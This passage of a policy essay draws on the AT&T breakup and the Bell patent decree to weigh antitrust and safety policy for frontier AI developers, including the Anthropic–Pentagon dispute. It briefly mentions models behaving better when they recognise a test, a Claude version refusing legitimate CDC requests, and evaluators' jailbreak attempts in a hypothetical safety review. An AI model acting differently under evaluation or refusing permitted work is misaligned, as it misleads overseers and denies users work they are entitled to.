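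Loss of control is much harder to certify. Researchers have no agreed unit for how likely a model is to pursue goals its developer did not intend, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July models mainly to their limited capabilities, and no one can certify next year's model on that basis.

The FCC could also learn from experience, because it removed the restriction and the network kept working. Several years without serious harm from AI would not refute the developers' warnings in the same way, since the models might have been too weak to do what people feared.

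The comparison with AT&T's false alarm about network harm is a reason to ask whether anyone can measure the danger an AI company warns of, but it is no reason to assume that the warning is false. If evaluators can measure the danger, officials can set a limit for every developer and let newcomers meet it, as the FCC eventually did. If nobody can measure it yet, a leading company cannot show that a competitor's model is worse than its own, and officials cannot assume that either model is safe. That justifies caution toward all frontier models and spending on better tests, but it is a poor reason to trust established companies more than newcomers.

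### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T in 1953, when it sent the Attorney General a letter that AT&T had drafted, and again in 1981. Anthropic also began as a favored supplier. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*).

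In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object to those terms at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

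The dispute began that fall, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Vincent says the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, arguing that it was essential to national security. Lin pointed out that a company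 can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two laws and told military contractors not to do business with it. Amodei said in a March 5 statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the formal designation applied only to the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But the company told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

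Two courts have since reached different results. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had put its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had reason to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

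On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials of both parties. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

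The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two of Claude's competitors on August 31. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

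The Pentagon does not need to protect a supplier from antitrust enforcers if it can replace that supplier in about seven months. AT&T had claimed that critical military projects depended on it. Anthropic could not make that claim, and neither can Anthropic's competitors as long as the Pentagon can choose among several models.

The dispute also supports the premise that competition erodes safety. Anthropic insisted on two restrictions, and the Pentagon punished it and bought from other companies. But these were contract terms rather than safety research, and few customers can blacklist a supplier. If there had been only one frontier developer, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier, and one company's executives could have vetoed a military policy. Even people who like the restrictions might not want a private company to have that power.

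The case also shows how a danger no one has measured can be used against a safety-focused company. At a hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model, so they do not explain why the Pentagon should blacklist only Anthropic.

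Katsas's worry about overly constrained models has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But refusals are easy to count, so the Pentagon could give every vendor's model the same few thousand realistic tasks and reject any that refused too often. That would be much like certifying a telephone. According to Lin, the Pentagon instead relied on its loss of trust in Anthropic.

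### Which lessons carry over

Officials should ask the military for evidence when it vouches for or condemns a technology company. In 1953 the Defense Department adopted AT&T's opinion without checking it. In 2026 the Department produced its memorandum on Anthropic only after two of the three actions that Lin reviewed. An antitrust enforcer who receives a letter from the Pentagon about an AI company should find out who did the analysis and when.

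A regulator also needs technical staff of its own. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* draws this lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which took the FCC more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to carry out. The FCC had earlier taken seven years to decide the Hush-A-Phone complaint, which is a reason to give such a regulator deadlines as well.

The AT&T breakup is a poor model for AI policy because no frontier developer controls a network that its competitors must use to reach their customers. That could change if one company came to control the chips or data centers that the others need. Its competitors would then depend on it much like MCI depended on AT&T's local lines, and the company's safety research would not resolve that problem any more than Bell Labs did.

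The history of Bell Labs after 1984 applies more directly. AT&T and Lucent had no obligation to keep paying for basic physics, and eventually the laboratory's owners stopped. AI companies that fund safety research by choice can stop too, and their incomes are less secure than the Bell System's was. If an official grants leniency because of that research but doesn't make the research a condition, the leniency will probably outlast the research.

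## What officials can ask for in return

What officials should ask for depends on which part of a company's argument turned out to be true. If its safety research is valuable but private, they can make the company share it. If outsiders need frontier models to do the research, officials can require companies to give them access. If outsiders need money, a government can provide it. Officials have to accept less competition only if rivals must act together or one company must be large.

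### Sharing the research

The 1956 consent decree against the Bell System is the best-studied case of compulsory sharing. It ended the 1949 suit without breaking up the company, but it opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force, to almost anyone who asked. Patents issued before the decree were free, except to RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already exchanged licenses with AT&T. Later patents carried a reasonable royalty. This difference explains why Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported in 1956 that AT&T had to offer licenses at a reasonable rate, while economists usually describe the patents as free. Companies that used the free patents had to license their own to AT&T for a reasonable fee.

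Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted citations to measure how much other inventors built on the free patents, since a new patent must cite the patents it builds on, even free ones. To estimate how many citations the Bell patents would have received anyway, they compared each one with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations in the five years before 1949. They left out Bell patents published after the suit began, in case the suit had changed what Bell chose to patent. They found matches for 4,533 of the remaining 4,731.

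In the first five years after the decree, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations, relative to the matched patents. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, old companies. The large, old companies had probably found it easier to negotiate licenses before the decree.

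These estimates assume that, without the decree, inventors would have cited both groups of patents equally. Watzinger and colleagues support this by showing that citations to the two groups were level until its terms became known, and that companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell's patents more. Citations are still a rough measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them.

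The team found no increase in telecommunications, although 42 percent of the patents were mainly for that industry and its lack of competition had prompted the suit. A newcomer could use Bell's patents to design a better telephone but had hardly anyone to sell it to, because AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and banned outside telephones. In other industries, Bell owned inventions but didn't control the customers, and the decree kept Bell out of those markets. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

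Compulsory sharing could work fairly well among AI developers because their customers can switch. It would do less for a small developer that depends on a larger competitor for computing power.

Safety research is harder to share than patents, because a patent already describes the invention. Much safety work consists of code, data and practical experience, which a company has to hand over and explain. Bell Labs did this in 1952, when its engineers taught paying licensees how to make transistors. If a company cites its safety research when asking for leniency, officials could require it to release the code and results within six months. Details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard should go only to other developers and government evaluators.

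The main drawback of requiring companies to share safety research is that they have less incentive to do it. After the 1956 decree, Bell built less on its own patents, though the decline was smaller than the increase at other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was limited because Bell was a regulated monopoly. AI developers lack that security, so they might cut back more. To preserve some incentive, officials could allow a royalty on later discoveries, as the decree did. A company could also evade the requirement by relabeling its best safety work as product development, or by publishing results that nobody can reproduce. If it publishes more but no other developer adopts its methods, the policy is probably failing.

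### Access for outside researchers

Evaluators mostly study unreleased models by invitation. An American executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before a frontier model's release, according to Schnabel and Crane. They point out that a company willing to allow more time might fear falling behind its competitors, and companies that agreed on a longer review could face an antitrust suit. They want Congress to protect such agreements, but Congress could also make them unnecessary by requiring every frontier developer to allow the longer review.

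The European Union already requires another industry to give researchers access to internal data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The regulator checks that the researchers are independent and can keep the data secure. If a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, the platform can ask for changes, but it has to propose an alternative. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. However, researchers could not apply for internal data until October 2025, three years after the law was adopted, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

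The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded project led by Northeastern University, lets researchers study a model's internals without giving them a copy of its weights. Researchers send an experiment to the project's computers, which run the model and return the results, including its internal activations. The project uses open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study Claude or GPT. But a frontier developer could run outsiders' experiments on its own computers in much the same way, with a regulator choosing the researchers and settling disputes about publication.

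Supporting outside teams would not be very expensive for a large developer. If 20 teams each used 100 chips around the clock for a year, at $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $35 million, or 0.05 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue of about $68 billion. The company would also have to pay engineers to help the teams and guard against theft. A small frontier developer might need a subsidy.

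Access does little good if researchers get too little time, a weakened version of the model, or no right to publish. Officials should be suspicious if outside teams almost never find a serious problem that the developer had not already reported.

### Public money and computing power

If cost is the only obstacle to safety research, a government can pay for it without granting anyone leniency. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that cost about £225 million, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the machine would need almost 18 months to train one model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It is much better suited to experiments on existing models. An experiment that used 500 chips for a week would occupy less than a tenth of the machine.

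The United States has had a pilot version of a National AI Research Resource since January 2024. It gives researchers computing power, data and models, but relies partly on donations from technology companies, which researchers might hesitate to criticize. *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft that Obernolte's office published, has a section on expanding capacity in AI science. Congress could also raise the money through a levy on developers. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a company with $68 billion in annual revenue would pay $68 million a year and have no say in how researchers spent it.

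Without a levy, taxpayers pay for the chips, which become outdated within a few years. Public funding can also subsidize the wrong work, because university researchers have their own reasons to make models more capable. Officials could detect this by checking the allocation records for safety projects that waited months while other projects used most of the computing time.

### Permission for rivals to cooperate

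A business review letter from the Justice Department is the mildest response to companies that say they need to work together, because the department keeps its freedom to act if the plan proves harmful. But Schnabel and Crane say these reviews often take months. A 30-day deadline for safety requests would help. If letters keep arriving after the models in question are on sale, companies will stop asking for them.

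Officials can also grant permission for bad reasons. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) describes reports that the Justice Department's career antitrust staff initially opposed a consent decree in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, but that the Attorney General's office overruled them after meetings with political staff. The 1956 decree was also a private bargain. The court took no testimony and decided no question of fact or law, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). Officials who approve an AI safety agreement should publish any evidence they relied on, so that others can tell whether the approval had a factual basis.

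A safe harbor, a law that shields conduct meeting stated conditions, would give companies firmer protection. On July 23, ten days after Schiff and Banks filed their amendment to the defense bill, they introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) as a separate bill. It expressly protects agreements to delay or limit AI for safety reasons, which the amendment did not clearly do. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement if it was likely to increase the risks overall, as might happen if two careful developers paused and a careless one took the lead.

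Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, think its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. But like the amendment, the bill would keep the companies' notices secret, and customers cannot sue over an agreement they do not know about. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *One Pager* (2026) on the bill lists boycotts among what stays illegal, but the bill's part on delays has the same gap as the amendment's.

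The bill also has no expiry date. Congress set the 2015 cybersecurity law on which the bill is modeled to expire after ten years, and that law lapsed for several weeks in 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time. An expiry date can interrupt useful work, but a law that lets competitors hold back products should still have one, because otherwise the companies that benefit don't have to show that it works. Congress could let the safe harbor expire after three years, require approval for each delay, publish a summary of each agreement, and forbid boycotts outright. If companies repeatedly extended the same delay without improving the safeguards, that would suggest they were using it to limit competition.

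A legal duty would remove the need for many of these agreements. If the law barred all developers from releasing models that failed a specified test, no developer would have to trust the others to wait. Opponents of an exemption can support such a duty. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that on the day Hawley rejected an exemption, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

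In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries. The agency could update the tests as models change, but Congress would have to give it money and authority, and hiring staff would take time. A bad rule would also bind everyone, not just the members of an agreement. The agency has fallen behind if models keep passing the official tests and then causing the harm they were meant to prevent.

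### Utility regulation and separation

If one company had to be large, its competitors could no longer discipline it, and a regulator would have to do some of that instead. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several layers of the AI industry are already highly concentrated, and that rules set in advance would work better than later antitrust suits. Their proposals draw on network and utility regulation, including separating businesses and requiring equal treatment of customers. Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, also consider after-the-fact enforcement too slow for technology markets.

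Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, objects to regulating partnerships between technology platforms and AI developers in advance. He thinks they are most likely an efficient division of labor, in which platforms supply money and computing power and developers build the models. He has a good case as long as developers can change partners. If a cloud company used its control of computing power to hold back a developer that competed with its own models, the partnership would start to resemble Western Electric's position in the Bell System. Ferguson's concern about suppliers of chips, power and construction, reported by Broadband Breakfast, is similar.

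The telecommunications result in the Bell patent study supports separation in such a case, because free patents did not help equipment makers while AT&T controlled their customers. But separation can destroy real savings. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models, and profits from its other businesses help pay for its AI research, including safety research. A milder rule would let Google keep all of this but require it to rent computing power to competitors on the terms its own developers get. Google could still evade the rule by reserving its best chips for itself or by setting a meaningless internal price. A regulator could detect this by comparing how long outside and internal customers wait for the same chips.

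Utility-style regulation could also make research a duty, which AT&T's bargain did not do. A regulator that approved a company's prices could require it to spend, say, 1 percent of its revenue on published safety research and have auditors check the spending. On revenue of $68 billion a year, that would be $680 million. The drawback is that the regulator acquires an interest in the company's survival and may come to see newcomers as a threat to the research budget. If the regulator's case against a newcomer depends on figures that only the regulated company can produce, the regulator is probably protecting the company instead of supervising it.

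### A worked case: three developers and a 90-day delay

Suppose Congress has passed a safe harbor under which the Justice Department must approve each joint delay in AI development. Three frontier developers ask the department for permission to "coordinate the pace of development". They say that their newest models can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, that they need 90 days to build better safeguards, and that each would lose too much ground by waiting alone.

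The word "pace" is too broad to approve, so the department asks government evaluators to test all three models for the specific danger, and they find it in two. The department excludes the third model from the delay because holding it back would not make anyone safer from a virus and would spare the other two companies a competitor. The third model's developer can release it right away and gain customers because its model is safer, which gives all three companies a reason to build safeguards earlier next time.

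The department then asks the other two companies for their internal release plans, to check whether they need an agreement. If both had already decided to wait 90 days, the agreement would add nothing. But suppose each planned to release in two weeks because it expected the other to do the same. Then the companies' claim holds up, and the agreement could give the public up to 76 more days before each release. The department approves it on five conditions.

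| Condition | Purpose | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement covers only these two models and ends after 90 days | Keeps competition alive in everything else | Either company delays another product to match its rival |
| The companies communicate only through an evaluator, about the danger and the safeguards | Keeps prices and product plans private | Messages about customers or sales |
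| Neither company uses its delayed model internally except to test it and build safeguards | Prevents a head start over its own customers | Computer logs that show other work |
| Both companies give other developers any safeguard that works | Gives the public a share of the benefit | Other developers cannot reproduce it |
| Neither company cuts off or penalizes a developer outside the agreement | Prevents a boycott | An outsider loses computing power or access to a model |

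The department publishes these terms without any details that would help someone make the virus. A company that breaks a condition loses its protection from the day of the breach, and customers can then sue it for triple damages.

The department also settles in advance what counts as success. Evaluators will make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from each model despite its safeguards. If all 300 attempts fail, the evaluators can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind would succeed. Someone may still invent a better method of attack, so the companies have to keep monitoring the models after release. A company whose model passes on day 50 can release it that day without waiting for its rival, so the two still compete to solve the problem first.

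If a model fails on day 90, its developer can apply for one extension, but must show what it has tried and why more time would help. The model won't become safer just because the permission runs out. The developer could keep holding it back on its own, but only a law that applies to every developer could require it to.
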